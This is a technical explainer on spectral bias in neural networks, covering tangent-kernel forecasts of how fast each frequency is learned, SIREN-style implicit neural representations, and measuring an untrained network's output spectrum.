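# Spectral bias in neural networks and predicting what a network will learn from its untrained outputs

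## What spectral bias is and what a forecast of learning would have to say

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to fit the slowly varying (low-frequency) parts of a target before the rapidly varying (high-frequency) parts. The target is whatever the network has to reproduce, such as a curve, a photograph, a recording or a rule for labelling images. A network learning a photograph, for example, usually gets the sky and the large shadows right long before the blades of grass. Some researchers call this tendency the frequency principle. The strength of the bias depends partly on the network's design and starting weights, which are set before training begins. Several research groups have therefore tried to predict from an untrained network's output which signals it will fit well and which badly.

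A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sums through a fixed curve, the activation. Two activations that come up often below are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. A starting rule sets the initial weights, usually at random, so an untrained network already computes a function. This function is unrelated to the target, but depending on the starting rule, it can be nearly flat or fluctuate strongly.

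Training measures the mismatch between the network's output and the target on a set of training points as a single number, often the mean squared error. Gradient descent computes which direction to move each weight to lower that number, moves every weight a small step in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. Most of the experiments below use Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight.

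### Fitting the slow part first

The Fourier transform splits a function into waves of different frequencies and gives the strength of each. We measure the strength of one frequency by multiplying the function by a wave of that frequency at each point and averaging the products. For example, f(x) = sin(x) + sin(10x) is the sum of a slow wave and an equally tall wave that oscillates ten times as fast. From 0 to 2π, the average of f(x)·sin(10x) is 1/2, because f contains that wave and the positive products outweigh the negative ones. The average of f(x)·sin(5x) is zero, because the positive and negative products cancel. Repeating the procedure with cosines detects waves that are shifted sideways.

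The full list of strengths is the function's spectrum. For a function sampled at evenly spaced points, such as an image made of pixels, the discrete Fourier transform produces the corresponding list. In the spectrum of a smooth function, strength falls quickly as frequency rises. *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that if a function has m well-behaved derivatives, its strength at frequency k is at most some constant divided by k to the power m.

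Suppose a network with small starting weights trains on f. Its output begins almost flat, so the mean squared error is about 1, half of it from each wave. After a while the output follows the broad wave and runs through the middle of the ripples. The error is then about 1/2, all of it from sin(10x). The ripples grow in slowly over a longer stretch of training, and the error approaches zero only after they have formed. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes the same early stage for the milder target sin(x) + sin(2x).

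The error curve alone would not reveal which wave came first, since the two contribute equally. To find out, one has to take the Fourier transform of the output during training and compare it with the target one frequency at a time:

Δ(k) = |ĥ(k) − f̂(k)| / |f̂(k)|

Here f̂(k) is the target's Fourier coefficient at frequency k, which gives the strength and position of that wave, and ĥ(k) is the same for the network's output. A flat output gives Δ = 1 and a perfect fit gives Δ = 0. In the example, Δ(1) drops to nearly zero while Δ(10) is still close to 1.

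### The first experiments

Two groups reported the effect independently in 2018. The name "spectral bias" comes from *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* by Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), first posted online in 2018. They trained a network with six layers of 256 ReLU units to fit a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, 15, up to 50, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. They trained it for 80,000 steps, took the spectrum of its output every 100 steps, and averaged over ten runs in which the waves had different random shifts. The low frequencies reached their target amplitudes first.

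In a variant of this experiment, Rahaman and colleagues gave the waves unequal heights, from 0.1 for the slowest to 1 for the fastest, so that the fastest wave contributed a hundred times as much to the initial squared error as the slowest. The network still learned the slow waves first, so the order can't be explained simply by training removing the largest error first.

Rahaman and colleagues also tested networks that had already been trained on a target with frequencies from 10 to 50. They moved all the weights a set distance in a random direction, measured the spectrum again, and averaged the results over 100 directions. The high frequencies lost far more of their strength than the low ones. They conclude that weights must be finely tuned to one another to produce a high-frequency wave, so the settings that produce one occupy only a small volume among all possible settings. This is suggestive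 for forecasting, because an untrained network is a random draw from the possible settings. But the test covered only the neighbourhood of trained weights, which may look quite different from a random start.

In *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018) made a stepped target by rounding sin(x) + 2 sin(3x) + 3 sin(5x) to the nearest multiple of 2, and sampled it at 600 points between −10 and 10. Their network had four hidden layers of tanh units and initial weights drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. They tracked Δ(k) at the first four peaks of the spectrum, and the peaks converged strictly in order from low to high frequency.

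They then used two standard collections of labelled images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). The number of possible frequencies grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and an MNIST image has 784, so a full Fourier transform is impractical. They instead measured frequency along the single direction in which the images differ most. Both a fully connected network and a convolutional one (which slides small filters across the image) again learned low frequencies before high ones.

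Because a single line covers little of a 784-dimensional space, Xu and colleagues added a coarser test in their 2019 paper. They averaged the labels of images with similar pixel values, treated the averaged part as low frequency and the remainder as high frequency, and compared the relative errors of the two parts. The low-frequency error fell much faster in every case, including for VGG16, a much deeper image classifier.

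In one of their experiments, the low-to-high order failed when the starting weights were large. They trained a tanh network to reproduce a photograph, once with starting weights of standard deviation 0.08 and once with standard deviation 1. The first five peaks of the spectrum converged from low to high frequency with the smaller weights, but in no clear order with the larger ones.

Their theory suggests why. It covers an idealised network with one hidden layer of tanh units. Consider the weight that connects one such unit to the output, and let w > 0 be the weight on the unit's input. The push that frequency k gives to the output weight is proportional to

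A(k) / (e^(πk/2w) − e^(−πk/2w))

where A(k) is the error remaining at that frequency; a further factor between −1 and 1 depends on how the waves line up. Apply this to sin(x) + sin(10x) while both waves are still equally wrong, and leave the alignment factor aside. At w = 1, frequency 10 pushes with about seven ten-millionths of the force of frequency 1. At w = 10 the ratio is about seven hundredths. Large starting weights thus remove most of the handicap of the fast wave. This is the simplest case of a link between how a network starts and what it learns first.

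Work since 2025 has extended the observation to newer kinds of model and also qualified it. *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (2026) reports a test with a small image generator whose training images contained exactly two frequencies. The generator learned the low frequency rapidly, but the high one never appeared during training. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues from an analysis of very deep networks that the bias favours the dominant patterns in the data as the network receives them, which are often the low-frequency ones. If a first layer recodes the input so that its frequencies cluster around some value other than zero, the network learns frequencies near that value before the low ones.

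Rahaman and colleagues had already placed their inputs along a flower-shaped curve instead of a circle, keeping the signal along the curve the same. The bias weakened as they added petals. "Low frequencies first" is therefore a good default for plain inputs and small starting weights, but it doesn't always hold, so a forecast based on the particular network can add to it.

### Frequency of a function and frequency of an image

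In work on images, "frequency" has two meanings that people often confuse, and Xu and colleagues distinguish them explicitly. Image frequency is how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next within a picture. It is low for a photo of a blank wall and high for one of a gravel path. Spectral bias concerns response frequency, which is how quickly the network's output changes as its input changes.

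A labelling rule can have a high or low response frequency regardless of how much fine detail the pictures contain. For pictures made only of black and white pixels, one possible rule is the parity function, which labels each picture by whether its number of white pixels is even or odd. Flipping any one pixel changes the label, so this rule has about as high a response frequency as a labelling rule can have, even on pictures that are almost entirely blank. If the rule instead labels pictures by whether they are bright overall, flipping one pixel rarely changes the label, however much fine texture the pictures contain.

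*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) examines which frequency components of a picture a classifier relies on. These are image frequencies, and they don't directly show the order in which the classifier learned the parts of its labelling rule. People may confuse image frequency with the frequency of the function a network computes partly because only image frequency is easy to measure. Belis and colleagues point out that filtering an image takes much less computation than filtering that function over all possible images.

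### Networks that store a single signal

The two meanings of frequency coincide for implicit neural representations, the kind of network used in most tests of forecasting. An implicit neural representation is trained to store one signal by mapping coordinates to values. For a photograph, the input is a pixel's position and the output is its colour. The network's function over positions is the picture, so the network's response frequency is the picture's image frequency. Jayasundara and Patel (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations*, stress how far this departs from ordinary machine learning, since the network's weights are the stored signal rather than a means of predicting a signal held elsewhere. The same scheme works for sound (time in, amplitude out), video and three-dimensional shapes.

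Image fitting is convenient for testing forecasts. The target is fully known in advance, and it has two input dimensions instead of 784, so its Fourier transform takes little compute. We can compute the spectrum of the untrained network's output in the same way and view that output as a picture. Training also takes little enough compute to repeat many times, which is why Dadela, Kania and colleagues (2026) chose images for a large comparison of designs and settings in *Spectral Energy Centroid*. The effect of spectral bias is also easy to see, since a network that has not yet learned the high frequencies produces a blurred picture.

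SIREN is the best-known design made to counter the blur. In *Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions*, Sitzmann, Martel and colleagues (2020) replaced ReLU with a sine in every layer. The first layer computes sin(ω₀·Wx + b), where x is the position, W and b are adjustable, and ω₀, the embedding frequency, is a number fixed before training. Positions run from −1 to 1, and Sitzmann and colleagues set ω₀ to 30 so that the sines go through several full periods across the picture. Raising ω₀ makes the first layer vary faster.

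The effect is visible before any training. Kania, Mihajlovic and colleagues (2024) noticed in *FreSh* that the size of the evenly coloured patches in an untrained SIREN's output image indicates the size of the image features the network can easily learn. Other designs have a counterpart to ω₀, such as the spread of the random frequencies in networks that first convert positions into a fixed set of waves.

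Sitzmann and colleagues found that a value of 30 worked well in all their applications. Kania and colleagues tried values from 30 to 140 on five images from different collections. For every image, a higher value worked better than 30, and the best value differed from image to image. Finding the best value by brute force means training a network at every candidate value, and much of the work on forecasting aims to avoid this.

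These studies score reconstructions by peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. A higher PSNR is better: a gain of 10 dB means a tenfold reduction in squared error, and a gain of 3 dB roughly halves it. At 30 dB, the typical error is about 3% of the full brightness range. Sitzmann and colleagues fitted a 300-frame video at close to 30 dB, about 5 dB better than a ReLU network, which means less than a third of the squared error. PSNR combines the errors at all frequencies into one number, so it does not show which frequencies are missing. A blurred picture can still score fairly well because natural images have most of their strength at low frequencies.

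### Order, speed, final error and unseen data

Someone who inspects an untrained network might claim to know the order in which it will fit the parts of a target, the number of steps it will need, its final error, or how well it will do on data outside the training set. These are separate claims, though people tend to treat them all as "what the network will learn". In some of the experiments above, one holds and another fails.

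Claims about the order in which frequencies are learned are the easiest to check, by tracking Δ(k) and noting for which frequencies it drops below some threshold first. They are also the easiest to get right by accident, because "low before high" is correct for most ordinary networks and can be predicted without looking at the network. Inspecting the untrained output improves on that default only if it also identifies the exceptions, such as the photograph network with large starting weights. Order also gives little help in choosing between two networks that both learn low frequencies first, since one may take a hundred times as long as the other.

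Learning speed has to be measured as the number of training steps needed to reach a stated error, with the training procedure held fixed, because a different step size changes the count. In some cases, the speed can be derived theoretically from the tangent kernel, a function that describes how a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another.

It is hard to tell whether a network will reach a lower final error or is only learning faster. Kania and colleagues compared SIREN at the default embedding frequency with SIREN at a frequency chosen by comparing the untrained output with the image. Averaged over the five images, the chosen frequency was ahead by 1.85 dB after 500 training steps, 1.19 dB after 5,000, and 0.63 dB after 15,000 (31.81 against 31.18), so most of the early advantage came from faster learning. Both networks were still improving, the default one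 by about 2 dB over the last 10,000 steps, so the comparison doesn't show whether any gap would remain with more training.

For someone with a budget of 1,000 steps, a wave that would take a million steps to learn is effectively unlearnable. But a forecast of final error has to specify when in training it applies. Otherwise a network that is learning slowly looks the same as one that will never learn the target, as with the two-frequency image generator.

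Two networks can fit the same training data well and still perform differently on unseen data. In 2018, Xu and colleagues trained two networks on a staircase function, the line y = x rounded to steps of 0.5. One started with weights of standard deviation 0.1, and its initial output was flat. The other started with weights of standard deviation 10, and its initial output fluctuated wildly. Both fitted the 600 training points well. On 1,200 test points from the same interval, the first did well, but the second's output was full of spurious fluctuations. Xu and colleagues attributed these to the initial output, because training corrects the function at the training points but nothing removes the fluctuations between them. Similarly, in the photograph experiment, the network with large starting weights reproduced the columns of pixels it had trained on but filled the columns in between with noise.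 In both experiments, the untrained output was useful for predicting performance on unseen data but almost useless for predicting the final training error.

Fitting high frequencies better sometimes makes a network less accurate on new data. Xu and colleagues added random noise to a coarse sine wave and trained on 300 noisy samples. The error on clean test points fell while the network learned the main wave, then rose as it began to fit the noise, even though the training error kept falling. Rahaman and colleagues saw the same fall and rise on MNIST when they added a high-frequency wave to the labels. If a network is forecast to capture fine detail quickly, that is an advantage for storing a photograph but a drawback for learning from noisy measurements.

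The network fails differently on the parity function. With ten inputs, the function has 1,024 possible cases, and Xu and colleagues trained a network on 200 of them. A sample that small contains low-frequency patterns that the full function lacks. By their account, the network fit those patterns first, and its output over all 1,024 cases was wrong at almost every frequency.

Tests on implicit neural representations mostly don't address claims about unseen data. Dadela and colleagues note that these networks are typically trained on every pixel, with the explicit aim of reproducing the signal as closely as possible. A high PSNR on those pixels after a given number of steps supports a forecast of training error at that number of steps. Testing a forecast about unseen data requires holding some pixels out of training.

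## Calculating how fast each frequency will be learned

All of a network's outputs depend on the same weights, so a training step on one input also changes the output at others. The tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, measures how large these changes are. We can use an untrained network's tangent kernel to calculate how many steps the network will take to learn each part of a target, provided the kernel stays roughly the same during training. This is the most principled forecast available before training. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) still calls the tangent kernel the dominant theory of spectral bias.

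Let f(x) be the network's output at input x, and let θ₁, θ₂, … be its weights. The gradient of the output at x is the list of derivatives ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ, each of which gives the change in the output per unit change in one weight. The tangent kernel of two inputs is the inner product of their gradients:

K(x, x′) = Σᵢ ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ · ∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ

The kernel is large when a step that raises one output also raises the other, and zero when the step leaves the other unchanged.

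### The error equation

Take n training points x₁ to xₙ, and let r(x) be the error at x, meaning the output minus the target. Let the training loss be half the mean squared error, (1/2n) Σⱼ r(xⱼ)². One step of gradient descent with step size η then changes the weight θᵢ by

−(η/n) Σⱼ r(xⱼ) · ∂f(xⱼ)/∂θᵢ

If the step is small, the output at x changes by the sum, over all weights, of each weight's change times ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ. Substituting the expression above makes the products of derivatives add up to the kernel:

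change in r(x) ≈ −(η/n) Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) · r(xⱼ)

For two training points that are close neighbours, K might be 1 for each point with itself and 0.8 for the two points together. If both errors equal 1, each falls by (η/2)(1 + 0.8) = 0.9η per step. If one error is 1 and the other is −1, each shrinks by only (η/2)(1 − 0.8) = 0.1η. The network therefore removes the shared error nine times as fast as the difference. Neighbouring inputs have similar gradients, so the corrections add up when both outputs need to move in the same direction and nearly cancel when they need to move in opposite directions. Fitting a high-frequency wave requires opposite corrections at nearby points, so the network learns it slowly.

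With n points, we put the values K(xᵢ, xⱼ)/n into a square matrix H. Because H is symmetric, it has n patterns of error, its eigenvectors, that keep their shape from step to step and only shrink. These are the modes. Mode k has an eigenvalue λₖ, and multiplying the mode by H multiplies it by λₖ. Any starting error is a sum of modes. If cₖ(t) is the amount of mode k left after t steps, then

cₖ(t) = (1 − ηλₖ)ᵗ · cₖ(0) ≈ exp(−ηλₖt) · cₖ(0)

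Reducing a mode to a fraction ε of its starting size takes about ln(1/ε)/(ηλₖ) steps, or 3/(ηλₖ) steps to reach 5%.

If the step size exceeds 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, the error in the fastest mode grows instead of shrinking. As *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* explains, mode k therefore needs on the order of λ_max/λₖ steps. This number depends on how widely the eigenvalues are spread. Doubling all of them would not change it, because the step size would have to be halved.

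### Making the forecast

The procedure for a particular network is:

1. Choose n inputs, either the training points or a representative sample of them.
2. Compute the gradient of the untrained network's output at each input, with respect to every weight.
3. Take the inner product of every pair of gradients and divide by n to get the matrix H.
4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of H, scaling each eigenvector to length 1.
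5. Subtract the target from the untrained output, and take the inner product of this starting error with each eigenvector to get cₖ(0).
6. Read off each mode's learning time from its eigenvalue. The predicted mean squared error after t steps is (1/n) Σₖ cₖ(0)² (1 − ηλₖ)²ᵗ.

The calculation doesn't use the target until step 5, so the same eigenvalues can be used to make forecasts for many photographs or recordings. The untrained output also matters at step 5, because any fluctuations in it become part of the error that training has to remove.

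Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, computed the eigenvalues for a small convolutional network on MNIST and a network with one wide hidden layer on CIFAR10, using 2,000 images at a time and ten random starts. Both networks had a few very large eigenvalues and many small ones, so each would learn a few patterns quickly and the rest far more slowly.

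The eigenvectors are often hard to interpret. For a particular frequency, one can instead sample a wave of that frequency at the chosen inputs, giving a list of values v, and compute vᵀHv/vᵀv. This is the average of the eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the wave lies along each eigenvector. If v is itself an eigenvector, the result is its eigenvalue.

The main practical obstacle is the size of the calculation. A photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 inputs, so H would have about 4.3 billion entries, and each gradient has one entry per weight. One can use a sample of the pixels, or use the spectrum of the untrained output as a substitute that takes less computation.

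### Frequency 10 against frequency 1

Suppose the waves are modes and λₖ is proportional to 1/k². Frequency 10 then takes 100 times as many steps to learn as frequency 1. For the target sin(x) + sin(10x), when the slow wave's error has dropped to 5% of its initial value, the fast wave's error is still at 97%. The highest frequency learned grows as the square root of the number of steps, so learning a range of frequencies ten times as wide takes 100 times as many steps.

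Duraisamy (2026), in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, made this forecast and compared it with training. The network had four layers, 128 hidden units and tanh activations, and the target was a sum of four waves of equal amplitude with frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 15. Averaging the kernel over 256 grid points as described above gave eigenvalues that fell as k to the power −2.01. This predicts that frequency 15 will take about 225 times as long to learn as frequency 1, and in training it took 158 times as long. The forecast got the order in which the frequencies were learned right and the scale roughly right, overstating the ratio by about 40%.

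The exponent 2 is common, but some designs have a different one. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) analyzes a simple network in which the highest frequency learned grows only as the fourth root of the number of steps, so frequency 10 would take about 10,000 times as long to learn as frequency 1. This is a good reason to compute the eigenvalues for the network being used.

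### Inputs on a circle or a sphere

In one setting, the eigenvalues have an exact formula. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, studied a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units whose inputs are evenly spaced points on a circle. They trained only the first layer. For a very wide network of this kind with bias terms (adjustable constants added to each unit's sum), the kernel of two inputs separated by an angle φ is

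K = (1 + cos φ)(π − φ) / 4π

This kernel falls smoothly from 1/2 for identical inputs to 0 for opposite ones. It depends only on the angle between the inputs, so rotating the circle doesn't change it, and its modes are exactly the sines and cosines. The eigenvalue is 1/(π²k²) for odd frequencies k from 3 upwards, and approaches that value for even ones as k grows. Frequency 30 therefore takes almost exactly 100 times as long to learn as frequency 3. Frequency 1 has an extra 1/8, which makes its eigenvalue more than twice what 1/(π²k²) would give. By the exact formula, frequency 10 takes about 217 times as long as frequency 1.

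To test the formula, Basri and colleagues trained networks on one frequency at a time and counted the epochs (passes through the training data) needed to reduce the error to 5% of its starting value. They then estimated the power of k at which the number of epochs grew. They did the same for inputs on an ordinary sphere, where the theory predicts growth as k³.

| Network | Inputs on | Predicted power | Measured power |
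|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, no bias terms (even frequencies) | circle | 2 | 2.15 |
| One hidden layer, bias terms | circle | 2 | 1.94 |
| Five hidden layers | circle | 2 | 1.94 |
| Ten hidden layers with skip connections | circle | 2 | 2.11 |
| One hidden layer, no bias terms (even frequencies) | sphere | 3 | 2.74 |
| One hidden layer, bias terms | sphere | 3 | 2.87 |
| Ten hidden layers with skip connections | sphere | 3 | 3.13 |

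The predictions agree well with the measurements, even for deep networks that the formula doesn't cover. But Basri and colleagues scaled the predicted curves by a constant to fit the measurements, so the test supports predictions of relative learning times and provides little evidence about the actual number of steps. The lowest frequencies also took slightly longer to learn than predicted, because the random initialization affected them more.

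Their best-known illustration supports the order of learning but is poor evidence for the rate, where it agrees less well with the formula. A network learning a sum of two waves, with frequencies 4 and 14, fitted the lower-frequency wave after 50 epochs and the whole target after about 22,000. The whole target took about 440 times as long, whereas the formula gives a ratio of about 15.

For inputs on a sphere in d-dimensional space, the learning time grows roughly as k to the power d once the frequency k is large compared with d. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that the eigenvalues at low frequencies are much larger than this rule would give. For MNIST, which has 784 inputs, the lower bound on the eigenvalue for frequency 2 is of order 1/783. The power rule would give 2 to the power −784, which would make even that frequency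 practically impossible to learn.

### Frequencies that never arrive

The network learns a frequency more slowly when its eigenvalue is smaller, and doesn't learn it if the eigenvalue is zero. Basri and colleagues found that if the ReLU network on the circle has no bias terms, the eigenvalue is zero for every odd frequency from 3 upwards.

The reason is that a hidden unit without a bias term computes max(0, w·x), which equals half of w·x plus half of |w·x|. On the circle, w·x is a wave of frequency 1, and |w·x| contains only even frequencies because it has the same value at opposite points. A wave such as cos(3θ) has opposite signs at opposite points, so no sum of these units can produce it, however wide the network is or however long it trains.

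Basri and colleagues trained on odd frequencies on the circle and stopped after 1,800 iterations, when training had had no significant effect on the error. They also fitted 51 samples of cos(3θ) by fixing random first-layer weights and solving for the output weights. The result passed through all 51 points, but it was built from even frequencies and swung wildly between the points. With bias terms added, the network learns odd frequencies about as fast as neighbouring even ones. The kernel calculation would have revealed this fault before training, whereas the rule "low frequencies first" would have predicted that frequency 3 is easy to learn.

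### Uneven data

The modes of the kernel depend on where the training points lie. Belis and colleagues note that the modes are Fourier waves if the kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs and the data are uniform. The pixels of a photograph form an even grid, but most training sets are clustered. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that networks still favour low frequencies when the data are uneven. The speed of learning then varies from place to place.

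Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, returned to the circle and let the density of training points p(x) vary in steps. They showed that each mode u(x), with eigenvalue λ, obeys

u″(x) = −p(x) · u(x) / (πλ)

The same equation describes a vibrating string whose mass varies along its length. A mode oscillates faster where the data are denser, as the string's ripples are shorter where it is heavier. The mode's local frequency is proportional to the square root of the data density p(x), so the time to learn a wave of frequency k near x is proportional to k²/p(x). If the data are four times as dense in one region as in another, the network learns a wave of frequency 10 in the denser region in the same time as a wave of frequency 5 in the sparser one. For networks with two and ten layers, the local frequencies of numerically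 computed eigenvectors closely matched the predictions.

In their demonstration, the target was a slow wave plus a fast one, and the data were dense on one half of the circle and sparse on the other. The network took 40 epochs to fit the slow wave in the sparse half, and by then it had fitted most of the fast wave in the dense half. This makes it harder to avoid fitting noise by stopping training early, since the network may fit the noise in densely sampled regions before it has learned the signal elsewhere.

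### How wide, and for how long

Everything so far assumes that the kernel barely changes during training. This is a reasonable approximation for very wide networks, in which each weight has to move only slightly to change the output, so the gradients stay close to their starting values. The approximation becomes exact in the limit of infinite width. For real networks, we need to know how wide they must be for the approximation to be accurate enough.

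Early theorems required extremely wide networks. The one that Basri and colleagues relied on in 2019 requires a width that grows as the seventh power of the number of training points. For the 1,001 points in their experiments, that is about 10²¹ hidden units, before counting several other factors. They used 4,000 units and still measured nearly the predicted exponent, so the condition is much stricter than necessary.

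Cao and colleagues showed that the width a network needs depends on which part of the target it has to learn. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can be too narrow to fit its training data fully and still learn the modes with large eigenvalues, at the rate those eigenvalues predict.

Bowman and Montúfar extended the guarantee to deep networks, including convolutional ones, by limiting it to the early part of training. Let T be the time at which training stops, measured as steps times step size, and let ε be a tolerance. They proved that, with high probability, the mean squared gap between the network's actual error and the kernel's prediction stays below t²ε at every time t up to T. The average is over all possible inputs, so the result also applies to unseen data. A width of order T⁴/ε² and a training set of order T²/ε² are enough for this guarantee, up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed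 T, the width can therefore grow in proportion to the number of training points.

This guarantee is strongest for the frequencies that are easiest to predict. Bowman and Montúfar show that a width proportional to λ⁻⁸ is enough to learn all modes with eigenvalues down to λ to a given accuracy. If λ falls as 1/k², that width grows as k¹⁶, so doubling the highest frequency multiplies the width by 65,536. Much narrower networks can work in practice, as Duraisamy's 128 units suggest. But theorems of this kind give little assurance about the fine detail in a photograph, which is usually what one wants to predict.

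The proof also requires smooth activations, which rules out ReLU, and a starting output of exactly zero, which Bowman and Montúfar arrange by subtracting two identical copies of the network. It covers training only up to time T because the kernel may adapt to the target later. The whole derivation assumes plain gradient descent with small steps, while many image-fitting experiments use Adam. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) suggests that spectral bias is stronger with smooth activations, small learning rates and standard gradient descent, so a forecast from the kernel may overstate how much more slowly a network learns high frequencies than low ones in other training setups.

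### When the favoured modes are not the low frequencies

Frequency does not appear in the error equation. The network learns low frequencies first when the modes with large eigenvalues happen to vary slowly, and two papers from 2026 show how easily that can change.

Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, studied models that add up a fixed set of functions and train only the multiplier on each. A very wide network behaves like such a model near its starting weights, with the derivatives ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ as the fixed functions. When the fixed functions were waves of equal size with frequencies up to 20, the error at every frequency shrank by exactly 1% per step, so there was no spectral bias. If the fast waves are smaller than the slow ones, the low frequencies are learned first again, because a smaller wave has a smaller eigenvalue. If the fast waves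 were larger, the high frequencies would be learned first.

They also separate two reasons why a frequency may be missing from the output. The model may be learning it slowly, in which case more training helps, or the fixed functions may be unable to reproduce it. They define the capacity at a frequency as the share of that wave's squared strength that the model can represent. If the capacity is 0.1 and the target is that wave alone, the output at that frequency settles at a tenth of the correct height, and more training doesn't raise it.

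Learning time is harder to predict for a wave that is not a mode, because its error splits among several modes. The error shrinks quickly at first, then slowly once only the slow modes remain. The average rate vᵀHv/vᵀv therefore gives only a lower limit on the learning time, measured relative to the best fit the model can reach. Wang and Gu derive tighter limits from the full set of eigenvalues. For one wave in a two-dimensional model built from polynomials, these limits put the learning time between 2,167 and 4,682 steps, and training took 3,090. The limits were often too loose to determine which of two frequencies is learned first. Of 496 pairs of frequencies, they determined the order for 206 with polynomials and 317 with waves of decreasing size, and the lower frequency came first in all of those pairs.

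The kernel also explains why the very deep networks in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* favour the dominant patterns in their data. The paper analyses networks with tanh and sine activations whose starting weights are scaled to the critical point, where a very deep network preserves the differences between inputs. At this scale, the kernel for two inputs to an extremely wide and deep network becomes proportional to the correlation between the network's outputs for them. For inputs of moderate size, this is close to the correlation between the inputs themselves, so the fastest modes are the main directions in which the training examples vary.

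The same analysis puts numbers on the effect of the first layer. Suppose that layer converts a single coordinate into many sine waves whose frequencies are random, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The eigenvalue for frequency k is then proportional to

exp(−(k − μ)²/2σ²) + exp(−(k + μ)²/2σ²)

With μ = 0 and σ = 3, frequency 10 takes about 245 times as long to learn as frequency 1. With the mean shifted to μ = 10 and the same σ, frequency 1 takes about 81 times as long as frequency 10. Someone who assumed that low frequencies are learned first would predict the wrong order for the second network, but the kernel calculation would give the correct order for both.

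These formulas describe the limit of infinite width and depth, and a real network's kernel can differ from what they predict. In *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, networks with independent, normally distributed starting weights had increasingly erratic eigenvalues as their depth approached their width. Networks with orthogonal starting weight matrices, where each layer preserves angles and scales all lengths equally before the activation, stayed close to the theory. For a deep network with independent normal starting weights, computing the kernel from the network's own gradients is safer than using the formulas.

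## Measuring the spectrum of an untrained network's output

A network's initial spectrum is the strength of each frequency in its output before any training. It can replace the tangent kernel and is computed without gradients, by evaluating the network on a grid of inputs and taking a Fourier transform of the outputs. For a high-resolution photograph, this took Kania and colleagues at most 50 seconds per candidate setting, about 1% of the training time. The method suits inputs with one or two dimensions, such as time in a recording or position in a picture.

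The procedure is:

1. Draw a set of weights from the starting rule that training will use.
2. Evaluate the network at N evenly spaced points per dimension, over the same range of coordinates as in training.
3. Take the discrete Fourier transform of the outputs, separately for each colour channel.
4. Discard the constant term, which is the coefficient at frequency zero.
5. Square the size of each remaining coefficient and add up the squares of all coefficients with the same frequency.
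6. Discard the frequencies above a chosen limit, which can be at most N/2.
7. Repeat steps 1 to 6 with new weights, about ten times in all, and average the results.
8. Divide by the total, so that the strengths sum to 1.

Dadela and colleagues add up the coefficients this way, while Kania and colleagues use different rules for steps 5 and 6. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar procedure on a 64-by-64 grid to compare network designs.

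### The grid

With N points per dimension, one can reliably measure frequencies only up to N/2 cycles across the grid, which is 32 cycles when N is 64. A faster wave still shows up in the spectrum, but at the wrong frequency, an error called aliasing. For example, a sine wave with 60 cycles, sampled at 64 points, takes the same values as an upside-down sine wave with 4 cycles. An untrained network whose output fluctuates rapidly can therefore look smooth on a coarse grid. One can check for this by doubling N and seeing whether the strengths at low frequencies change.

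The number of cycles also depends on the range of the inputs. A SIREN for images starts with first-layer weights drawn between −1/2 and 1/2. If positions run from −1 to 1 and the embedding frequency is 30, the first-layer waves complete at most 30/2π, or about 4.8, cycles along each side of the picture. If positions run from 0 to 1, the maximum is 2.4. Someone who measures the spectrum on one range and trains on the other will misjudge every frequency by a factor of two. At an embedding frequency of 200, the highest that Kania and colleagues considered, the first layer alone reaches 31.8 cycles when positions run from −1 to 1, which is almost the limit of 32 cycles for a 64-point grid.

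The edges of the grid introduce a further error, because the discrete Fourier transform treats the grid as one period of a repeating pattern. If the output at the left edge differs from the output at the right edge, the repeated pattern has a jump there, which contributes energy that falls only as 1/k². At high frequencies, this energy can hide the spectrum of a smooth network. Inputs on a circle have no edges, so they avoid this error. For other inputs, one can fade the output to zero towards the edges, and should then fade the target in the same way.

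### Adding up the coefficients

The constant term is the average of the output. Kania and colleagues discard it because the network can correct its average by adjusting one constant in the last layer, so the term is easy to learn at any embedding frequency. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, calculated that in a ReLU network with two hidden layers and seven binary inputs, the constant term accounts for more than 80% of the untrained output's expected energy.

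The size of a coefficient is its magnitude, and the square of the magnitude is its energy. A wave a tenth as tall as another has a tenth of its magnitude but a hundredth of its energy. Energies add up to the mean squared output, apart from a fixed factor, so each one is a share of the output's total variation. Magnitudes do not add up in this way, and they give more weight than energies do to weak waves, which are usually the fast ones.

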